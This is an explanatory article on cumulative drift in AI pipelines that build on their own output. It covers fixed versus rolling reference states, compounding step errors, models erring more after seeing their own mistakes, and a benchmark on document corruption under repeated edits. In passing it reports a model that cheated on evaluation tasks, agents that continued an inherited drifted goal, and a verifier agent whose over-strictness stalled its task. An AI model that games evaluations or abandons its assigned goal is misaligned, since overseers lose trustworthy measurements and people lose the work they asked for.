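# Cumulative drift in iterative AI pipelines and when an intermediate result may become the new reference state

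## What are cumulative drift and a reference state?

Cumulative drift is the total departure from a fixed starting point that builds up over many steps, whether or not any single step looks wrong. AI systems are prone to it when they build on their own output. For example, a model might edit a contract forty times, each time starting from its previous edit, or an agent might rewrite its own instructions every night and keep the rewrites that score well. Whether anyone notices the drift depends a good deal on the reference state, which is the version people judge each new result against. The reference state can stay fixed or change as the work proceeds.

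### Models, agents and pipelines

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own, but an agent can because it has other code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests to wherever they need to go.

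A pipeline is a series of steps, run by one or more models, in which each step takes an earlier step's output as input. The artefact is what the pipeline passes on and changes, such as a document, codebase, plan, memory file or agent configuration. According to *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026), other software may parse, store or execute a model's response between calls, or pass it to another stage. Drift differs from component failure because every part can do its job while the chain as a whole moves away from where it began.

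In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) changed some material that had no bearing on a policy memo and then had several systems update the work. Systems that ran in an ordinary agent loop rewrote the memo anyway and frequently brought the unrelated material into it. Rosen and Rosen worry that a polished final text can hide inconsistencies in the work behind it, and that these may compound over later revisions. The compounding is a prediction, because each of their two tasks tested only one update. Official guidance in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) nevertheless recommends that developers who combine several agents examine how errors accumulate over time.

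### How drift differs from errors, noise and "model drift"

If the third edit of a contract deletes the termination clause, the error occurs in one step, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the second and third versions. Cumulative drift is harder to find because it builds up over many steps. For example, thirty edits might each soften the wording a little, changing "must" to "should" in one place and "should" to "may" in another. Each version differs only slightly from the one before, but the final version no longer contains the original obligation.

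Large errors can also contribute to the total. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that the frontier models it tested degraded 25% of document content after 20 interactions, and attributes the damage to a few severe errors. "Cumulative drift" therefore refers to the size of the total departure, whether it came from many small errors or a few severe ones that nobody caught.

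Noise is variation in a score when nothing about the system has changed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model's output repeatable. In another set of experiments, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts to differences between runs of the same configuration. This noise does not accumulate. If an unchanged agent is run ten times, the tenth score is as likely to be above the first as below it, whereas ten real losses would each lower the score. On any one occasion, however, a small real loss looks the same as an unlucky run.

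"Drift" also has an older meaning in machine learning, which is easy to confuse with cumulative drift. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled medical devices uses "data drift (or concept drift, or model drift)" for changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure that may make a device perform worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates two of these terms. In data drift the inputs change, as when a clinic begins to see older patients. In concept drift the right answer for a given input changes, as when doctors adopt a new treatment guideline. Both can happen while the model stays unchanged. Cumulative drift is a change in the artefact or the system itself, and it can happen even if the world stays the same. A long-lived pipeline may undergo cumulative drift and the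 older kind at once, which makes a fall in its scores harder to explain.

### What can drift

Three things can drift in a pipeline: the artefact, an agent's behaviour during a long run, and the system itself as people or agents update it.

Documents and code are the plainest examples of artefacts that drift. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a codebase that evolves through repeated rounds of AI-written changes, calls the danger "quality drift". Each round produces code that passes its own tests, but those tests don't show whether the accumulated changes have made the software better or worse. Memory files can drift too. An agent that summarises its notes, and later summarises the summary, loses detail each time and may also exaggerate what remains. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's preference that repeated summarising gradually distorts.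 It measures drift by converting the present memory and a trusted ledger of the facts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculating the distance between them. This distance can't be calculated if only the latest summary remains.

An agent's behaviour can drift within a single run even if its configuration stays the same. Agents divide a long task into temporary subgoals, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for cases in which a subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. The resulting actions may be locally reasonable. In one example, an agent whose role is to verify answers is so intent on admitting only those beyond doubt that it holds up the overall task. Drift can also pass from one agent to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent agents kept to the goal of maximising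 profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a history in which weaker agents had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

The system drifts when successive updates change how it behaves. Developers often adjust a prompt to fix one complaint after another. Each change may seem innocuous, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes, but together they can alter the system's behaviour substantially, and users may report faults that the tests never caught. The system can also behave differently when its own code is unchanged, because a model provider releases a new version or someone revises the documents from which the system retrieves facts. When an agent edits its own prompts or tools, the system and the artefact are no longer separate, because the pipeline is passing on and changing the agent's own configuration.

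### Candidates, incumbents and reference states

Most of the terms for handling drift concern the decision, made by a person or an automatic rule, whether to keep a new version. A candidate is a new result or version proposed for adoption. The incumbent is the version in use when the candidate arrives. The reference state is the version against which people judge later candidates, and it may or may not be the incumbent. Promotion is the decision to adopt a candidate as the new incumbent, the new reference state, or both.

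That last definition covers two decisions: whether a version is good enough to replace the one in use, and whether to measure every later version against it. A team may have good reason to adopt a version without making it the yardstick. Suppose a new version of a support agent answers customers faster but is slightly less accurate. The team can accept that trade and put the version into service while still measuring accuracy against the older one. If the new version also becomes the yardstick, later comparisons will no longer show the loss of accuracy, and the next candidate won't be held to the older version's accuracy.

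Whether the yardstick moves is what separates a fixed reference from a rolling one. A fixed reference stays the same while candidates come and go. A rolling reference moves to each newly accepted version. Rolling references are common in practice, often as a default that nobody had to think about:

- TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has a component that evaluates newly trained models. The sample code in TensorFlow's *エバリュエーター TFX パイプライン コンポーネント*, the Japanese edition of the component's guide, sets the baseline to the "latest blessed model", meaning the most recent one to pass the checks. Passing therefore also moves the yardstick.
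- *The Kitchen Loop* ends each round by asking whether the system is at least as good as it was before that round.
- Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, offers a sample release record whose baseline is the previous production version.

Teams have sensible reasons to compare each new version with the previous one. The previous version still runs, users have it today, and if something gets worse, there is only one recent change to blame.

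Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, separates the decision to adopt an update from the decision to change the reference state. A successful candidate becomes the incumbent, but the reference changes only when a separate audit approves a replacement. The scheme is a mathematical proposal supported by a simulation, and Lonkar has not tried it on a working agent.

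### Ten revisions that each lose 0.8 points

A worked example shows how much the choice of reference can matter. A pipeline revises a document ten times, and a test suite scores the document out of 100 after each revision. An alarm sounds if a revision scores more than 1 point below its reference. The original scores 90, and each revision lowers the score by 0.8 points.

| Version | Score | Loss against predecessor | Loss against original |
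|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | – | – |
| Revision 1 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revision 2 | 88.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 (alarm) |
| Revision 5 | 86.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 (alarm) |
| Revision 10 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 (alarm) |

With a rolling reference, each comparison shows a loss of 0.8, which is under the limit, so no alarm sounds even though the document has lost 8 points by the tenth revision. With the original as a fixed reference, the alarm sounds at the second revision, when the loss reaches 1.6. Each judgement under the rolling reference was correct by its own rule, but that rule measures only the loss since the previous revision, not the total.

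More generally, if the alarm allows a loss of *m* points per comparison, a rolling reference allows a total loss of up to *n* × *m* points over *n* revisions. A fixed reference keeps every accepted version within *m* points of the original, however many revisions there are. With a rolling reference, a stricter alarm only slows the loss. If the limit is halved to 0.5 points, revisions that lose 0.4 points each still add up to a loss of 8 points, over twenty revisions instead of ten. In drug trials, statisticians call the same pattern bio-creep, in which a series of treatments, each slightly worse than the last, gradually lowers the standard.

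The example assumes exact scores, but real scores are noisy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for coding agents in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so by the same scaling a 0.8-point change would take about 56. Few teams will pay for that many runs to check one small edit. Comparing with the original gets easier as the loss grows, because an 8-point loss stands out from the noise far more clearly than a 0.8-point one.

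### When a fixed reference grows old

Always comparing results with the original is not a complete remedy, because a reference that never moves can become too easy to beat. Suppose that in the example a stronger underlying model raises the document's score from 90 to 96. A later revision could then lower the score to 89, losing more than the whole improvement, without triggering the alarm, because the alarm still measures from 90 and the result is only 1 point below that. A rolling reference would have caught a sudden drop of that size at once.

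A fixed reference can also lose its relevance. Jarmak observes that test sets decay even when their files stay the same. As work moves to new frameworks and tools change, a set that once captured serious failures gradually comes to test only a narrow historical workflow. The stored version may even stop running because the software environment it depended on has disappeared. If it fails on current infrastructure, Jarmak advises halting promotion until someone understands why, since the comparison has lost its fixed point. A table of old scores cannot replace the stored version, because it cannot be used to tell whether the candidate or the testing conditions have changed.

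Anthropic ran into a related problem with its harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of the text it could handle, so engineers added resets to the harness. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, so the resets were unnecessary. A test that required later versions to keep the resets would have preserved them anyway.

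Lonkar's proposal partly addresses this by using both kinds of comparison. A candidate has to beat the incumbent on at least one main objective, such as the share of tasks it completes, and stay within a set margin of a fixed reference on every capability the owners have chosen to protect. This guards against slow decline in the protected capabilities while requiring progress over the incumbent. Lonkar accepts that the reference can still become obsolete. Replacing it requires a bridge test, which compares the proposed new reference state directly with the old one.

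## How do small errors add up over many steps?

In the worked example above, each of the ten revisions lost exactly 0.8 points. In a real pipeline, most steps go well, a few go wrong, and a later step sometimes repairs an earlier error. The total drift therefore depends on how often steps err and on what happens after an error.

### The chance that every step goes right

If a pipeline has *n* steps, each step is correct with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the result, then the chance that the result is correct is *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and solving for *n* gives the number of steps the pipeline can complete with probability *s*, which is *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this number the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

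| Accuracy of each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

At 99% accuracy per step, about half of all runs contain an error by step 69, and keeping 95% of runs error-free limits them to five steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% allows ten times as many steps at the same success rate, although a single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

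### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as independent, but they may cluster in certain runs, for example because an agent misreads its instructions at the start. Suppose half of all runs are flawless and the other half have a step accuracy of 98%. The average step accuracy is still 99%, but about 62% of runs get through 69 steps without an error, compared with the 50% predicted by the formula. After 300 steps, about half of the runs are still error-free, while the formula predicts 5%.

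Accuracy may also change as the work goes on. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. The success rate fell faster than *p*ⁿ and collapsed around a characteristic length. Their fitted law has one parameter for the basic error rate and another, α, for how strongly errors accumulate. When α is 1, the law reduces to *p*ⁿ. With a basic error rate of 0.01 and an α of only 1.02, for example, the success rate at 69 steps would be about 7%.

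Another assumption is that nobody fixes mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of ruining a contaminated one. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% survive.

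Agents don't always make such repairs, even when they could. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover in general.

*p*ⁿ gives the chance that a run has no errors, but it doesn't measure how far a run with errors has drifted from its starting point. A misplaced comma and a deleted termination clause each count as one error.

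### Three ways drift can grow

Suppose each step moves the artefact some amount along a scale, such as the points in the worked example. How its distance from the starting point grows depends on whether the movements reinforce each other, cancel out or meet resistance.

With a constant bias, every step moves the artefact by *b* in the same direction, so after *n* steps it is *nb* from where it started. An editing model that shortens the text a little every time would produce this pattern.

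If random changes are independent and average zero, many of them cancel. When each has standard deviation σ, their variances add up to *n*σ² after *n* steps, so the typical distance from the starting point is σ√*n*. An editor who is as likely to add a sentence as to cut one would produce roughly this pattern in a document's length.

Something may correct part of the drift at each step, such as an editor who keeps rereading the original brief. If a fraction *a* of the existing distance *d* from the original remains and each step adds *b*, then *d*(*t*+1) = *a*·*d*(*t*) + *b*. The distance stops growing when each step adds as much as the correction removes. Setting *d* = *ad* + *b* gives *d* = *b*/(1−*a*), which is 5 for *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5.

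The table starts all three at zero, with *b* and σ both equal to 0.5 and *a* equal to 0.9.

| Steps | Constant bias | Random changes (typical distance) | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 200.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A real pipeline can combine these patterns, and larger random changes may mask a small bias. Suppose the bias is 0.1 per step and the random changes have a typical size of 1. Nobody would notice the bias in a single step. After 100 steps, however, the bias and the random changes each contribute about 10, and after 400 steps the bias contributes 40 and the random changes about 20.

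Plotting the distance from the original against the number of steps helps tell the patterns apart. Doubling the number of steps doubles the distance under a constant bias and increases it by about 41% under random changes. With a pull back, the distance eventually levels off. A single measurement isn't enough, because random changes and a pull back both give a distance of 5 at step 100 in the table. Repeating the pipeline from the same original also helps, because biased runs all move the same way while random ones scatter around the start.

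A more direct test is to plant a known error and follow it. With a pull back of *a* = 0.9, half of the planted error disappears within about seven steps, while under the other two laws it stays. This test also guards against a false sign of stability, since a distance can level off simply because it has reached its maximum, as when a document has lost all its original content.

### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

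In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift in conversations follows the third pattern. In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while each new turn pushed them towards a chattier style. In another, models played customers with fixed goals, such as booking a flight. At each turn, the researchers compared the test model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the gap as KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

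The gap fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model, rather than continuing to grow. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals reduced the average gap by 6% to 12% and raised their answers' scores, which another language model assigned, by 16% to 27%.

That is evidence against the idea that models inevitably get worse with every turn, but it doesn't show that cumulative drift stops. The gap measures how differently two models would continue the same conversation at a given turn, not how far the conversation has drifted since it began. As with a rolling reference, the gap can stay the same size at every turn while the total drift grows.

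The evidence for a pull back is also weak. Dongre and colleagues found that a large gap at one turn tended to shrink at the next. However, their estimates of *a* in the formula above were about −0.05 and −0.43 for the two Llama models without reminders. A value near zero means that almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next. Random scatter around a fixed level would also produce this shrinking, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one even if nothing is pulling it down. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, which is too short to rule out slow growth.

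### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

To test the assumption that accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues wanted a task where failure could not come from missing knowledge or a bad plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alone" is 46 and "adult" is 84, the total after both is 130. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

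The researchers ran this test on seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. The models could look up and add numbers almost perfectly when each task was tested separately, but they had difficulty combining the two while keeping track of the total.

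Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The researchers scored each update separately, so if a model's total was already off by 10 and it added the next number correctly, that turn still counted as correct. The decline therefore meant that models were making new mistakes more often.

Accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Some models did decline in that case, but accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Since the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is good evidence that the errors caused the extra mistakes. They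 call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it occurs because training teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is the likely continuation of a record full of them.

Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, yet their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

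Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by earlier errors in the conversation. Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on was as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue a pattern, and that starting each turn without the reasoning from earlier turns may also help. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation.

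The paper's best-known figures come from a different test, which measures how many words a model can process in a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the *p*ⁿ formula, GPT-5's result would correspond to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and newer ones have since replaced them. The test covers a single response, so it doesn't show how many times a pipeline can safely pass a document from step to step.

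### Do the same patterns appear in later tests?

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, process a 400-step ledger and write a running count of the records on every line. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then planted an error by raising one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, so its count stayed 10 too high. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps.

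One part of the task was to flag records the model had seen before. The model's error rate on this part rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Some of the increase came from records that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run. A rising error rate can therefore reflect harder steps as well as a less reliable model.

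The planted count persisted but did not grow, unlike in self-conditioning, where old errors make new ones more likely. A model can also inherit an old error and do everything else correctly, and this appears to be common in practice. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to errors specific to long sessions. In the largest group of these errors, the model's latest work was correct but relied on a wrong result from earlier.

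Self-conditioning is harder to show in realistic work because a difficult task can cause both the first error and the second. Lee (2026) addressed this in *Capable but Unreliable* by comparing runs in which the same model succeeded and failed at the same task. The data covered 22 models and 108 tasks in ordinary software such as calendars and spreadsheets. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used. After a call to a tool outside that list, the chance that the next call would also be outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher. Successful and failed runs looked much alike for the first half and separated clearly only later, which suggests gradual drift. But using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that chooses an unusual but valid approach may need several such tools in a row.

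In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first fault came earlier, typically 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. The two findings are compatible if an early misunderstanding has little effect on which tools an agent uses until the agent has done much work based on it.

### Do longer tasks fail as the formula predicts?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents might have a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. If so, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*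 (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger difference than the formula predicts.

Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). New analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task continues, which would be an encouraging result.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support this conclusion. The curves compare different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder for an agent than others of the same length. Suppose every task has its own constant risk. Agents soon fail at the high-risk tasks, so the successes at greater lengths come mostly from the low-risk ones. The combined curve then flattens as if the risk were falling. Zhao simulated this case and obtained the same kind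 of curve that had persuaded Ord.

Repeated runs of the same task show whether an agent always fails at certain tasks or occasionally fails at any task. When Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data, no model showed clear evidence that its risk of failure falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the risk appeared to rise for at least part of the task. In the newer release, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. To check this, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

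Recent benchmarks don't settle the question either. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D worlds, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still have trouble with longer sequences. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the decline was much smaller in a different harness. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated shop, most models scored higher over a full year than in short tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 0.700 to 0.976. The year-long test used another harness, which let models think for longer and condensed their history as it grew, so the improvement may have come from those changes.

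Time horizons are becoming harder to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR declined to give a firm time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

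## How much does a document change when models edit it repeatedly?

To measure drift in a document, researchers have to separate requested changes from unwanted ones. A contract should look different after twenty edits, so comparing it with the original doesn't by itself reveal damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft, solves this problem by pairing each edit with a second instruction that reverses it. A model that carries out both correctly recovers the original document, so any remaining difference is an error.

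### How DELEGATE-52 works

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles, recipes and Python code. It has 310 work environments, about six per domain. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten pairs of edits, and a few distractor files that cover a related topic but don't affect the edits.

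One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a new session, merge those files into a single ledger in chronological order. The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any errors, and uses a different pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. The model never sees the original ledger or its earlier conversations again, so errors can pass from one step to the next only through the document. This largely rules out the self-conditioning described above, in which a model errs more often because the conversation is full of its own mistakes.

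Ten round trips make 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program compares the result with the original document. The score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(original, version after *k*/2 round trips),

where "sim" runs from 0 to 100% and a perfect model always scores 100%. The original serves as a fixed reference throughout, so the score measures cumulative drift directly.

The comparison has to ignore harmless differences but detect small, serious ones. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate parser for each domain to split documents into their meaningful parts. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes. GPT 5.4's ratings of how well documents had been preserved had a correlation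 of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores on the harder cases, where the two versions were of similar length.

### How much did the models lose?

All 19 models lost content, and the losses grew with every round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
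| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| Mean of all 19 models | 82.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and the whole group lost about half. A short test would have predicted these results poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

The averages also cover very different kinds of document. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models preserved repetitive and highly structured files best and ordinary prose worst. They also did worse at reorganising a whole document, for instance by sorting its contents into categories, than at making many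 local changes.

Weak and strong models damaged documents in different ways. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models, where most of the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but a wrong amount is harder to spot.

### What made the losses worse?

Laban and colleagues varied document length, the distractor files and the tools available to the model. A test of one round trip would not have shown the full effect of any of these changes.

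One experiment tested the effect of length by cutting documents from five domains to several sizes and keeping the edits the same. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Many contracts and reports are several times longer than 10,000 tokens.

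Removing the distractor files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. A developer who tested only one round trip would probably conclude that the files didn't matter.

In the main experiment, models had no tools and had to write out the whole edited document, which gave them a chance to damage parts that nobody asked them to touch. Four GPT models were also tested with a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run Python code. With these tools, they scored about 6 points lower on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1 fell from 49.5 to 40.4.

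For the three newer models, however, most of this gap appeared in the first round trip, and it barely grew afterwards. GPT 5.4 was 5.1 points behind after one round trip and 3.2 points behind after ten. The harness therefore seems to have caused extra damage early without making these models drift faster later.

### Does the damage build up gradually?

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, but less than 1% of what remained in the last. It kept 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had lost 5.7% each time, it would have kept 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, after ten.

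Individual runs also decline unevenly. Laban and colleagues found that models often preserved a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lost a large part of it at once. Critical failures, which they define as a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By model, the share ranged from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for GPT 5 Nano.

By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one critical failure. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 26.4 points, so the affected runs must have lost an average of about 48 points each to them. The score of 71.5 is an average over runs with and without critical failures, so it's possible that few individual documents scored near it.

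GPT 5.4's drops of less than 10 points still added up to about 6 points per run, close to the 8 points lost in the worked example at the start. So the slow decline in that example does occur, but in this benchmark the large failures took away about four times as many points. Stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had one.

A "large failure" may consist of many small mistakes. The researchers could measure the document only after a full round trip, which contains two edits, and a model might make dozens of small mistakes while rewriting a ledger once. Early errors can also cause later failures. In about 8% of the steps they examined from round trips that scored below 20, the model could no longer carry out the instruction because earlier errors had damaged the document. The data show that losses arrive suddenly, but not that every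 sudden loss has a single or recent cause.

### Why did the losses slow down?

Nothing in the experiment pulled the document back towards the original, because the models couldn't see it. There are two more likely explanations.

One reason the average rate of loss can fall over repeated round trips is that some documents are more fragile than others, the effect Zhao identified in the time-horizon data. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in every round trip. On average, 94.3% of the content remains after one round trip, the same as for GPT 5.4, but about 65% remains after ten, instead of the 56% that would remain if every document lost content at the same rate.

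The critical failures fit this explanation. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had one. If every run had faced that risk in every round trip, 78% would have had at least one critical failure by the tenth, but 55% did.

The other explanation is that later round trips repeated earlier edits, because most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had models repeat a single pair ten times. GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. The first time a model converts a ledger into another format and back, it may remove the details that cause trouble, so less can go wrong the next time. The researchers suspect that ten different edits would have done more damage than their main experiment shows.

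Both explanations also apply to the longest runs. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 66.8 after 40, 62.0 after 80 and 58.7 after 100. Laban and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in any of the four models they tested this way. But the decline slowed considerably, with each doubling of the run's length lowering GPT 5.4's score by about 5 to 7 points. The researchers added no new edits for these runs, so we can't tell from them what 100 different requests would do to a document.

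### What the scores leave out

The benchmark can use only reversible edits, which excludes summarising, cutting material and most rewriting for style, although these are common requests and could cause a lot of drift. The method can also miss mistakes. If a model puts a travel expense in the wrong file when it splits the Hack Club ledger, the chronological merge may put the entry back where it belongs, and the score won't reflect the mistake. In a check of individual steps, models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one case in six, which may have made some edits easier to reverse.

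The score measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits, not how often an edit goes wrong. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* can therefore mislead readers when it says that the best models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time". Laban told IT Brew that the results don't reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

In a Hacker News discussion of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison criticized the experiment's harness. He objected that reading a file and writing it back still passes the whole document through the model. Modern coding agents have tools that replace or insert a passage and leave the rest of the file alone. The models in the experiment could have done the same by writing Python code, but they often rewrote the file instead. Willison expected that an experienced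 engineer could get better results by improving the harness.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* largely accepts this point. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that the simple harness does not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the post gives no scores for such a system, so it doesn't show how much damage would remain.

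The exact percentages are also a poor guide to current systems, because stronger models have since replaced even the newest ones in the test. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4.

### Do better harnesses and newer models prevent unwanted changes?

Later benchmarks test better tools and newer models, but on single tasks instead of long chains of edits. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations, Word documents and PDFs. A program checked whether each agent had made the requested changes and left specified parts of the file unchanged.

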